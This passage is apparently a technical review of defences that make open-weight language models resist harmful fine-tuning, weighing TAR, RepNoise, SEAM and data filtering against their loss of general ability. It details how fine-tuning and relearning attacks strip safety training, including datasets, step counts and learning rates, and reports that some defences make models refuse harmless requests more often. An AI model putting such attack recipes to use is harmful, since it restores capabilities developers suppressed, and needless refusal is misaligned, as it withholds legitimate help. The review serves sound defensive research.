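# Defences against fine-tuning attacks: their cost in model utility, and training divergence as a measure of it

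## What a fine-tuning attack does, and what a defence must leave intact

Defences against fine-tuning attacks are changes that a developer makes to an AI model before publishing it, so that other people cannot easily retrain it for purposes the developer tried to rule out. They concern open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run the model privately and train it further, and a little more training may bring back behaviour that the developer had suppressed. Legitimate users depend on the same weights, and many also want to retrain the model, for example for translation or a company's paperwork, so a defence that obstructs attackers may obstruct these users too.

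A developer cannot take back an open-weight release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two cases at OpenAI. In 2025 the company reverted an update of GPT-4o, which it served from its own computers, after outside testers found the model excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because existing copies go on working. Users can also switch off any content filter that comes with the weights, so a safeguard has to be built into the weights themselves.

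### Fine-tuning and the two attacks

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is high when the model gives little probability to the tokens that actually follow. Each training step computes the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets how far they move. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a finished model, using a smaller, chosen set of texts.

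Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them, adds the product BA of two smaller matrices to a weight matrix W, and trains only B and A. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 (16 columns in B, 16 rows in A) adjusts about 131,000. Training fewer numbers makes fine-tuning easier for both attackers and ordinary users.

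Developers themselves use fine-tuning to make models safer. In refusal training, they train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Unlearning is more ambitious and aims to remove selected knowledge while preserving the rest. Both seem to make only shallow changes to the model. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites mechanistic studies suggesting that many unlearning methods hide knowledge without removing it from the weights. Casper's group finds that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone both kinds of safeguard within dozens of steps.

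A harmful fine-tuning attack reverses a model's refusal training by training it on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. It takes little data. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) reviews an early attack that used 100 question-and-answer pairs, and another that brought the refusal rates of several Llama 2 models close to zero for under $200. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) uses 5 to 100 harmful examples, with LoRA at rank 16, on six open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. A developer can also erode a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless data for an innocent task, which Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) class as accidental tampering in *TAMPERBENCH*, a test suite for attacks on open weights.

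Fine-tuning attacks often use BeaverTails, a dataset that pairs harmful questions, such as how to steal from an employer's cash register, with unsafe answers. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker makes one pass through 6,000 of its examples, six at a time. Every ten steps, a small classifier scores the model's answers to 64 test questions, and the attack reaches its target when the classifier labels more than 60% of them harmful. An undefended 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B, reaches that threshold after about 290 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and after 40 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵. The classifier can mistake broken, repetitive text for harmful text, so the answers also need to be checked for fluency.

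A relearning attack tries to recover knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. The usual test is WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on precursor knowledge for biochemical weapons. Rosati and colleagues train on 1,020 of the questions and test on 255 others. Before any unlearning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 51% of the held-out questions correctly. A Llama model of the same size, unlearned with a method called ELM, scored 20%, and twenty training steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ raised its score to 67%. The target here is again 60%, which is above the original model's score, so the test measures both new learning from the training questions and recovered knowledge.

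Unlearned knowledge can also come back when nobody is trying to recover it. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a model that had unlearned facts about fictional authors. Fine-tuning it on similarly structured questions about other authors restored names it had stopped producing.

According to *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), most unlearning papers use WMDP accuracy to measure forgetting and MMLU accuracy to measure general utility. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The two scores have to be read together, because a model that has lost its general abilities also does badly on WMDP. In the TRIAGE experiments, gradient ascent (unlearning by driving up the loss on the target data) left Zephyr-7B-β with a general accuracy of 26%. The relearning attack then raised its general accuracy to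 55%, so much of what looked like recovered hazardous knowledge was a partial recovery of the model's general abilities.

### The threat model

The defender of an open-weight model acts only once, before release. The attacker then chooses the data, optimiser, learning rate and number of steps, and can also change the architecture or the loss function. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also explicitly assumes that the defender does not know the attacker's dataset and has to simulate the attack with other data. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service has an easier job because it runs the training itself. Unlike a defender who releases the weights, it can filter the data, alter the training procedure or repair the model afterwards.

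*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* assumes that the attacker has too little computing power to train a language model from scratch. Rosati and colleagues also exclude attackers who can afford to distil the model by training a new one on its outputs, since an attacker with that much money could bypass the protected weights. An attacker within these limits can still fine-tune extensively, because thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues point out. They consider it an open question whether resistance to fine-tuning can ever be a meaningful barrier. They put the best independently confirmed resistance at around several hundred steps, although developers of defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples.

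The attacker also wants a model that works. Hossain and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the model complies more with harmful requests and keeps most of its general ability. In their experiments, the model may lose at most 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, another test of general knowledge and reasoning. Under that rule, at least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models they tested. Defences designed so that the attack ruins the model also assume that the attacker needs a working one.

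### Four conditions for a defence

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* turns this threat model into a checklist for defences. U₀ is the undefended model as released, D₀ is the defended model, and Dₜ is the defended model after t steps of harmful training. The function f measures harmfulness, g measures usefulness, and φ is the most harmfulness the defender will accept, such as the original model's level before any attack.

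- Resistance has a strong and a weak form. Strong resistance requires f(Dₜ) ≤ φ for every t, so that no amount of training makes the model harmful. Weak resistance requires this only up to some number of steps, which the defender pushes as high as possible in the hope of exhausting the attacker's budget.
- Stability requires g(D₀) ≈ g(U₀) on some reference data. Protection should not make the released model noticeably worse at harmless work.
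- Generalisation requires resistance to data that the defender never used. In-domain generalisation covers new samples of the same kind of harm. Cross-domain generalisation covers other kinds, as when a developer immunises a model with toxic text and the attacker trains on harmful questions and answers.
- Trainability requires that the defended model can learn a harmless task about as well as the undefended one, in nearly the same number of steps.

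To test resistance, the paper calls for training runs at a range of learning rates, from one too low for the model to learn anything to one high enough to ruin it, and for adaptive attacks by someone who knows how the defence works. To test trainability, it recommends tasks that the model does badly at first, because otherwise a test can't show whether the model learned anything.

The 2024 framework makes trainability optional because a defence without it still stops the attack. It also warns that people who want to do only harmless training would then have a reason to remove the defence. Later definitions require trainability. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) aims to make fine-tuning difficult on a harmful task "but not for other tasks", and Nguyen and colleagues also include adaptation to benign tasks. A model that nobody can fine-tune for any task does not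 meet these definitions, however well it resists attack.

### Three things that "utility" can mean

Papers reporting that a defence preserves utility usually mean the behaviour of the released model: its answers, fluency and benchmark scores. Stability and MMLU both concern this behaviour. Trainability is a separate kind of usefulness, and it matters most to people who chose open weights to adapt them. Utility also depends on how much memory and computing time the model needs. A defence can leave the outputs almost unchanged and still make the model larger. SpecDef, a defence that makes later training unstable, rescales some of a model's weight matrices and inserts extra matrices that cancel the effect on its outputs. When Rosati and colleagues applied it to every layer of a small model, the number of parameters rose from 360 million to 876 million.

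Benchmarks on the released model cannot detect a loss of trainability. Li and colleagues make this point about TAR and AntiDote, two defences whose training includes a term for preserving capability. The term applies to the model before any simulated attack, so it measures current behaviour but not the ability to learn. A model that responded weakly to every kind of training would pass this check, and it would also relearn very little.

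The appendix of *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* demonstrates a defence that trains Llama-2-7b-chat to refuse BeaverTails questions while raising its loss on the harmful answers. The researchers then attacked the immunised model with 300 harmful examples over 75 steps. GPT-4 rated its answers to 80 unseen questions on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, and the average after the attack was 1.22, the same as for the original model before any attack. The immunised model's loss on 100 samples of general text stayed close to the original's 3.87, so on these measures the defence appears not to have reduced the model's utility.

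The last test was VIGGo, a harmless task in which the model turns a sentence about a video game into a structured record. The original model scored only 0.1 on word overlap with the correct record, so there was plenty to learn, but the immunised model failed to learn the task. Measuring only the loss on general text would have missed this reduction in utility entirely.

The paper presents this small experiment as an illustration. It reports that learning rates above 8 × 10⁻⁵ did produce harmful behaviour, and it advises against using the method as a baseline. The harmfulness score was low because the model had stopped making sense. In the sample answers, it was producing strings of disconnected words by step 75.

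### Perplexity, and two meanings of "divergence"

Researchers often report the loss on general text as perplexity. If a model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its average loss in nats is L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and its perplexity is exp(L). A loss of 2.08 nats gives a perplexity of 8, which corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Each increase of 0.69 nats, the natural logarithm of 2, doubles the perplexity. The loss of 3.87 in the Llama-2 demonstration corresponds to a perplexity of about 48, and another 0.69 nats would raise it to about 96.

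The text is commonly WikiText, a standard language-modelling dataset. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses loss on it to compare unlearning methods that have done similar damage to the model's performance on general text. This loss is convenient, but it indicates behaviour less directly than a benchmark such as MMLU, which is why the 2024 immunisation framework recommends benchmarks.

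Training diverges when the optimisation steps overshoot and the loss grows instead of shrinking. Rosati and colleagues stop a run and record a divergence when the model's perplexity on 100 random samples from WikiText2 reaches twice its initial value. They count this as a success for the defence, reasoning that an attacker wants a useful model and has ended up with a broken one.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a probability distribution q is from another distribution p. Despite its name, it is unrelated to training divergence. The formula is KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)), which is zero when the two distributions agree. If p gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is about 0.51 nats. Developers of defences use it in the retain loss, the part of the training objective that penalises damage to harmless behaviour. Li and colleagues,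 for example, compute it between the next-token predictions of a reference model and those of the defended model, on data the defended model should still handle well, and training reduces this divergence.

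## How training a defence into the weights costs general ability

Developers include a retain loss because the rest of a defence's training tends to damage harmless abilities. A language model uses many of the same weights to answer a question about a dangerous virus and a school biology question, since both require grammar, general biology and following instructions. Changing the weights to spoil the answer about the virus can therefore easily spoil the harmless answer too.

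Gradients can be used to measure this overlap. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful text and g_b the gradient of the loss on benign text, and suppose for simplicity that both have length 1. Gradient ascent, the simplest defence, moves the weights a small distance η along g_h. The harmful loss then rises by about η, and the benign loss changes by about η(g_h · g_b). If g_h · g_b, which is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, is 0.6, the benign loss rises 60% as fast as the harmful loss. The benign loss stays the same, to a first approximation, only if the gradients are perpendicular.

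A retain loss adds a step down the benign gradient, which makes the update η(g_h − λg_b). If the cosine between the two gradients is 0.6, setting λ to 0.6 holds the benign loss steady, and the harmful loss rises by 0.64η instead of η. If the cosine is 0.9, λ must be 0.9, and the harmful loss rises by only 0.19η. Holding the benign loss steady therefore weakens the defence more when the two tasks have more in common.

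This calculation covers a single small step. Over many steps, a defence also changes the model's representations, the vectors of activations that each layer passes to the next. If a layer distorts its output for hazardous text, it may also distort its output for similar harmless text, and every later layer works from the distorted vectors. In the extreme case, a developer could get strong resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, but the model would be useless (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*).

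### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues developed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a training method in which the defender repeatedly attacks the model and adjusts it so that the attacks fail. In their main experiments, they tried to keep Llama-3-8B-Instruct from regaining hazardous knowledge of biosecurity, chemical security or cybersecurity.

TAR starts with a conventional safeguard, which for hazardous knowledge is a method called Random Mapping. This method assigns each token a fixed random vector and trains the model's activations on hazardous text to point towards those vectors, while an ordinary language-modelling loss preserves performance on harmless text. Random Mapping hides the knowledge from people who only ask the model questions, but it gives little protection against fine-tuning.

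The second stage consists of 750 rounds, each with four steps:

1. Simulate an attack. Starting from the current weights θ, fine-tune the model on hazardous text for 64 steps. Call the result attack(θ).
2. Compute the tamper-resistance loss of the attacked model on hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not use. This loss is low if the attack failed.
3. Return to the unattacked weights θ and compute the retain loss on harmless text.
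4. Add the gradients of the two losses, each multiplied by its weight, and update θ.

Computing an exact gradient in the second step would require tracking how all 64 attack steps depend on the starting weights. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed displacement of the weights, so it can apply the gradient computed at the attacked weights directly to θ. It also evaluates the loss at several points along each simulated attack, so one run represents attacks of several lengths.

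For biosecurity, the researchers simulate six attackers. The attackers train on one of two sources of hazardous biology text, or on a mixed schedule that switches from harmless to hazardous text partway through, each at two learning rates. The researchers added the mixed schedule after such attacks broke earlier versions of the defence. This lowered the average hazardous-knowledge score after 26 test attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%, so TAR's resistance depends partly on which attacks the defender simulates.

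The choice of tamper-resistance loss also matters. When Tamirisa's group maximised the attacker's own loss, as earlier work had done, that loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack but was low again later. They had more success maximising entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. It then equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 11.8 nats for Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens. TAR trains the model to stay near this maximum on hazardous text even while an attacker is fine-tuning it.

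In one biosecurity attack, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 nats (a perplexity above 1,000) for all 1,000 steps. Under the same attack, a model protected by LLMU, an ordinary unlearning method, recovered in fewer than 20 steps. Lengthening the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64 made the high plateau last longer, so a defender can increase resistance by using more computing time. But when the researchers repeated a 1,000-step attack with the data in five different orders, the plateau was consistent only for the first 500 steps.

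### The objective and what its weight trades

TAR minimises the weighted sum

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where E is the average over simulated attacks. The retain loss itself has two parts:

L_retain(θ) = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²]

The first part, L_LM, is the ordinary next-token loss on harmless text x, which preserves the model's predictions. The second part preserves the internal representations behind those predictions. It is the squared distance between the model's current hidden states on that text, h_θ(x), and those of the model before tamper-resistance training, h_θ₀(x).

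Tamirisa and colleagues fix λ_retain at 1 and vary λ_TR. Raising λ_TR gives the tamper-resistance gradient more influence wherever it conflicts with the retain gradient. The table shows their biosecurity results, including ablations (versions of TAR with one stage left out). General ability is measured by accuracy on MMLU without its biology-related subjects, and hazardous knowledge by accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Guessing would score 25% on either test. RMU is another unlearning method, but it offers no special resistance to fine-tuning.

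| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | General ability | Hazardous knowledge before attack | Hazardous knowledge after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Random Mapping only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| TAR without Random Mapping | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| TAR, λ_TR = 1 | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 |
| TAR, λ_TR = 4 | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

RMU lowers general ability by only 1.5 points, but the attacks undo most of its effect. Compared with the undefended model, TAR with λ_TR at 1 lowers general ability by 4.8 points and the score after an attack by 30.6 points. Raising λ_TR to 4 lowers general ability by another 7.8 points, but the score after an attack by only another 4.7. The researchers used λ_TR at 4 for their main biosecurity results.

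At that setting, TAR lowered general ability by 12.6 points, about 30% of the undefended model's margin over guessing. The chemical-security version lost 11.7 points and the cybersecurity version 7.5, and the average loss across all three versions was 10.6. Tamirisa's group describes this as a trade-off between benign capabilities and robustness.

The developers also tested whether TAR could keep a model refusing harmful requests after an attack. For this test, the tamper-resistance loss measures the attacked model's preference for a refusal over a harmful answer. They then trained the model on harmless instructions for another 100 steps to restore some of its ability. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation graded by another model, still fell from 8.1 to 6.3, a large loss of conversational quality. The gain in resistance was modest, as the average success rate of harmful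 requests after fine-tuning attacks fell from 72.5% to 63.9%.

TAR's retain loss covers only the unattacked model, so nothing in the objective preserves general ability after an attack. The developers report that when TAR keeps hazardous knowledge low after an attack, general accuracy is also low. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's responsibility. But they acknowledge that harmless users would have to make sure their fine-tuning data contained no hazardous text, or they might also end up with a poor model.

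Harmless fine-tuning worked in a small test. Two passes through economics texts raised the biosecurity model's accuracy on MMLU's economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazardous-knowledge score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The chemical-security model improved by 4.2 points on the same questions. These runs used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the lower rate used in the simulated attacks. The reported results include no undefended model for comparison, so it is unclear whether TAR meets the full trainability condition.

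### RepNoise: removing information from the representations

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) presents RepNoise, a defence designed to destroy the information in the harmful representations that ordinary safety training leaves in place, so that an attacker has to rebuild it. RepNoise does not use simulated attacks.

The researchers justify this with a simplified model of how likely training is to reach harmful weights within a given number of steps. The probability depends on how far the loss has to fall and on how many training paths lead to those weights. They argue that a defender can lower it by reducing the mutual information I(X; Z), which is how much information the representation Z of a harmful text X carries about X. The model's output Y depends on X only through Z, so I(X; Y) can't exceed I(X; Z). If Z were pure noise, both would be zero, and the output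 would carry no information about the harmful text.

The training loss has three terms:

L_RepNoise = ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent

The first term, ℓ_stability, is the ordinary loss on harmless text and serves as the retain loss. The second, ℓ_noise, measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random Gaussian noise, and training reduces this distance layer by layer. The distance is a KL divergence in the theory, but in practice the researchers use maximum mean discrepancy, which they can estimate from samples. The third term, ℓ_ascent, is the loss on harmful answers. It has a minus sign, so training increases it, as in gradient ascent.

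They compared these ingredients on Llama-2-7b-chat, using an attack with 10,000 BeaverTails examples at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. A classifier scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the attack raised the undefended model's average score from 0.05 to 0.74. Gradient ascent alone, which makes harmful answers less likely, also ended at 0.74, and adding the stability term lowered this only to 0.70. The full method, which also includes a noise term to disrupt the representations behind harmful answers, kept the score at 0.12 and did about as well at the two higher learning rates tested.

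RepNoise depends on changing the network's lower layers. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), freezing those layers removed nearly all of the protection, while freezing the upper layers made almost no difference. Every later layer depends on the output of the lower ones, so a defence that has to change them has more opportunities to disrupt how the model processes harmless text, although this experiment measured only protection and not damage.

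Rosati and colleagues report that RepNoise does not degrade the model's general capability and that the model can still learn harmless tasks. If so, the trade-off in TAR would not be inevitable. However, RepNoise seems to protect against a narrower range of attacks. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a RepNoise version of Llama-2-7B on a different set of harmful conversations, harmful requests succeeded 74.5% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary refusal-trained Llama-3-8B. The comparison is rough because the base models differ, but it shows no sign of protection. RepNoise is therefore weak evidence that a defence can provide strong resistance with little loss of general ability.

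### Independent measurements of TAR and SEAM

The capability losses described so far come from researchers testing their own defences. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained TAR and another defence, SEAM, into Llama models of three sizes. SEAM makes the gradients on harmful and harmless data point in opposing directions, so that training on harmful data damages general ability. Both defences aimed at refusal and used the same dataset of conversations.

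The group measured MMLU accuracy on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On all three model sizes, they measured the benign refusal rate and ROUGE-L using Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions. The benign refusal rate is the percentage of these instructions that the model wrongly declines. They detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording of an answer follows a reference answer.

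| Measure | Model size | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 8B | 68.0 | 63.0 | 47.4 |
| Benign refusals (%) | 1B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| | 3B | 0.4 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| | 8B | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| ROUGE-L | 1B | 29.0 | 28.9 | 22.9 |
| | 3B | 31.0 | 30.2 | 27.3 |
| | 8B | 31.6 | 31.3 | 28.9 |

SEAM lowered MMLU accuracy by 5.0 points and TAR lowered it by 20.6. SEAM removed about an eighth of the model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing, and TAR removed nearly half. Both defences also made the 8B model refuse more harmless requests, although it still answered more than 97% of them.

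The measured loss of general ability differs between MMLU and ROUGE-L. On the 8B model, TAR cut MMLU accuracy by 30% of its original value but ROUGE-L by less than 9%. An answer can share many words with the reference and still get facts wrong, so ROUGE-L is likely to miss some losses of knowledge. SEAM barely changed ROUGE-L, so a developer who tested only whether the model still followed instructions could conclude that SEAM had not reduced general ability.

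A large fall on a knowledge benchmark usually comes with losses in other abilities. Hossain and colleagues found that when a tampered model's MMLU-Pro score had dropped by at least 10%, its scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding had also dropped by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. That result concerns attacked models, but it suggests that TAR's 30% fall on MMLU probably came with losses beyond factual knowledge.

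TAR seems to harm smaller models more. It lowered ROUGE-L by 6.1 points at 1B, 3.7 at 3B and 2.7 at 8B, and benign refusals followed the same order, possibly because a larger model has more room to keep harmful and harmless tasks apart. But SEAM shows no such pattern. Kuo and colleagues also varied the length of TAR's simulated attacks between 4 and 16 steps to balance benign refusals against harmful compliance, and three model sizes are too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of such choices.

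### Which losses come from the objective

TAR lost 20.6 points of MMLU accuracy in this experiment, almost twice the 10.6-point average that its developers reported. The developers' MMLU figures come from versions trained to suppress hazardous knowledge, while Kuo's group trained for refusal. For refusal, the developers had run 100 rounds followed by the repair training on harmless instructions, whereas Kuo's group ran 750 rounds. Kuo's group also simulated much shorter attacks than the developers' 64 steps. No experiment varies these choices one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed, but the gap shows that the loss depends on how TAR is trained.

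The comparison of λ_TR values gives better evidence about the objective itself, because only the weight changed, and general ability fell by 7.8 points. Any defence that minimises the sum of a resistance term and a retain term faces this trade-off when the two gradients conflict. The weight sets the balance between resistance and general ability, and a better retain loss or better data can only reduce how much ability is lost for a given level of resistance. Kuo and colleagues apply their λ to the retain loss, so increasing it protects utility, the opposite of increasing λ_TR.

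Random Mapping, TAR's initial safeguard, is an implementation choice. On its own it lowered general ability by 7.6 points, while RMU lowered it by only 1.5 and hid hazardous knowledge nearly as well before an attack. TAR without Random Mapping lowered general ability by 4.8 points instead of 12.6, and its average score on hazardous questions after an attack was practically the same as the full method's. However, leaving out Random Mapping exposed hazardous knowledge in the released model, which scored 47.3% on those questions before any attack. This was higher than the average attacker achieved by fine-tuning the model, so an attacker would have done better to use it as it was. The results suggest that a less damaging initial safeguard could reduce the loss of general ability under TAR, provided that the later training works as well from that starting point.

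The retain data also matter. Tamirisa's group found that the instruction-following dataset in their first release contained a significant amount of hazardous text, so the retain loss was training the model on some of the material that the other term was meant to suppress. The released model was vulnerable to prompts alone. After they cleaned the data and retrained with the same settings, they no longer observed the vulnerability. A retain set has to cover the abilities worth keeping without including the knowledge to be removed, which is hard for neighbouring subjects such as virology and biosecurity.

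Kuo and colleagues hypothesise, more generally, that a model loses ability when an edit substantially changes its representations of benign text. TAR's retain loss penalises such changes, but only on the texts in the retain set and only as strongly as the loss is weighted. The hypothesis would explain why retain data and training length matter so much, although the benchmark scores alone don't establish it.

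### Removing the knowledge before training instead

TAR and RepNoise both modify a model that has already learned the hazardous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tested whether a developer can avoid the conflict by leaving that material out of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with text on topics related to biological threats and some without.

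Their filter has two stages. The first looks for terms from a blocklist, which another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of the training documents contain too few of these terms to need further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the remaining documents and removes those it classifies as hazardous. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes everything the blocklist catches, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. This version also removes harmless biology, because many benign documents mention pathogens.

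To check whether filtering reduced general ability, the researchers tested the models on MMLU questions outside biology, MMLU questions on high-school and college biology, and three tests of common sense and reading comprehension. They found no decline in unrelated abilities. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one on questions about biological threats, and no better than chance when those questions offered no answer options to compare.

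The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the hazardous documents for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The filtered models resisted this attack better than models protected by circuit breaking, a defence that trains small adapters to scramble the activations on hazardous text. O'Brien's group reports a more than tenfold improvement over existing defences of this kind. Circuit breaking affected general ability about as little as filtering did, but fine-tuning on ordinary WikiText articles undid its protection. The same fine-tuning did not restore hazardous knowledge in the filtered models.

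O'Brien's group chose not to compare filtering with TAR on the same model because TAR takes a lot of compute and is delicate. They also cite two earlier evaluations in which models trained with TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, produced disfluent text and lost unrelated abilities.

For hazardous knowledge, *Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that a model can resist fine-tuning attacks without losing much general ability. A model trained on filtered data never fully learns the hazardous knowledge, so later training doesn't have to remove it from weights that harmless tasks also use. Part of TAR's loss of general ability therefore seems to come from intervening after the model has learned that knowledge. Anyone trying to remove knowledge from a finished model would still face the gradient conflict.

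The largest gap in the evidence concerns the legitimate users closest to the filtered topics. The biology benchmark leaves out MMLU's questions on virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the hazardous-knowledge test, so a vaccine researcher might notice losses that the published scores do not cover. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss. Their models had no instruction training and were weaker than other open models of their size, so a cost that appears only in highly capable models would not have shown up. The 10,000-step result comes from the developers themselves, who chose and tuned the attacks.

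Filtering also requires more of the developer than a defence added at the end, because the developer has to decide what counts as hazardous before pretraining begins. A company that has already trained a model, or that builds on someone else's, would have to train again from the start to use it. A developer that identifies another hazardous subject after training faces the same choice between retraining and a late defence. The filtering itself takes little computation. The classifier used about 0.83% of the computation that went into training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 processors.

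Attacking the model still takes far less computation than pretraining it. The longest attack used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the number used in pretraining, and each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. O'Brien's group expects good data to be a greater obstacle than computing time, since the hazardous-knowledge dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Attackers can also supply the information a filtered model lacks without changing its weights. When the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered hazardous questions well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

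Filtering works less well when the aim is to make a model refuse. Harmful compliance and toxic language don't depend on a small set of precise facts that a developer can leave out. O'Brien's group found that models other researchers had trained on data filtered for harmful content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering can suppress knowledge but not general tendencies. RepNoise protects refusal, and Kuo's group trained TAR and SEAM for it, but no one has shown that a developer can make refusal strongly resistant to fine-tuning with so little loss of general ability.

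## Defences designed so that the attack ruins the model

A developer who can't keep a model refusing after an attack may still be able to make the attack useless. A model that produces only disconnected words doesn't help an attacker, even if it no longer refuses. Several recent defences aim for this, and their designers count a loss of general ability after harmful training as a success.

### The first self-destructing models

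Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed the idea as a last layer of protection once outsiders have a model's weights. They wanted to make harmful fine-tuning so expensive that an attacker would do just as well to start from scratch, while keeping the model useful for other tasks. An attacker pays in data and in computing time, and the researchers defined a measure for each. They tested only the measure for data:

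E(θ) = max M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max M(f(θᵣ, Dₙ))

Here Dₙ is a set of n examples of the harmful task, f is a training procedure, and M is performance on the task. The weights θ come from the released model, and θᵣ are random starting weights. Each maximum is over the procedures that the attacker has the resources to try. If the best attack with 50 examples reaches 80% accuracy from the released weights and 65% from random ones, the released model gives the attacker an advantage of 15 percentage points. A successful defence lowers this advantage to zero or below.

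Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) works much like the later method TAR. It repeatedly simulates several steps of fine-tuning on the harmful task, then adjusts the original weights to raise the loss on that task after those steps and to lower the loss on a task the developer wants the model to keep doing well. At the same time, it adjusts the simulated attacker's output layer and learning rate to lower the harmful-task loss, which makes the next simulated attack stronger. In a task with two answers, a model could achieve a high loss by always choosing the wrong one, but an attacker could then reverse its answers. MLAC therefore measures the loss after letting the simulated attacker correct the outputs.

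Henderson's group tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The model was supposed to identify each person's profession but not their gender. The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" or "their", because otherwise even a randomly initialised model could identify gender with over 90% accuracy after ten examples. After 50,000 steps of MLAC, they gave the attacker 50 attempts to find the best learning rate, batch size and other settings, and repeated this search six times.

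At every amount of data tested, the attacker did about as well starting from the protected weights as from random ones. An older method that removed gender information without simulating any fine-tuning had no apparent effect. Simulating 16 fine-tuning steps was enough to keep the attacker's performance near random, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps.

The protected model learned to identify professions from fewer examples than the ordinary BERT-tiny. However, MLAC had already trained it on that task, so the comparison favoured it. The researchers left to future work whether the protected model could still learn other harmless tasks.

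In this experiment, "self-destructing" meant that the pretrained weights were no longer useful for one harmful task. The model did not collapse, and it might have remained good at everything else. Later defences also try to destroy the model's general ability.

### SEAM: turning the gradients against each other

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, introduced SEAM, which tries to make every step towards harmful behaviour a step away from general ability. It does this by minimising the cosine between the gradient of the harmful loss, g_h, and the gradient of the benign loss, g_b:

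L_sd = (g_h · g_b) / (‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖)

The cosine reaches its minimum, −1, when the gradients are exactly opposed.

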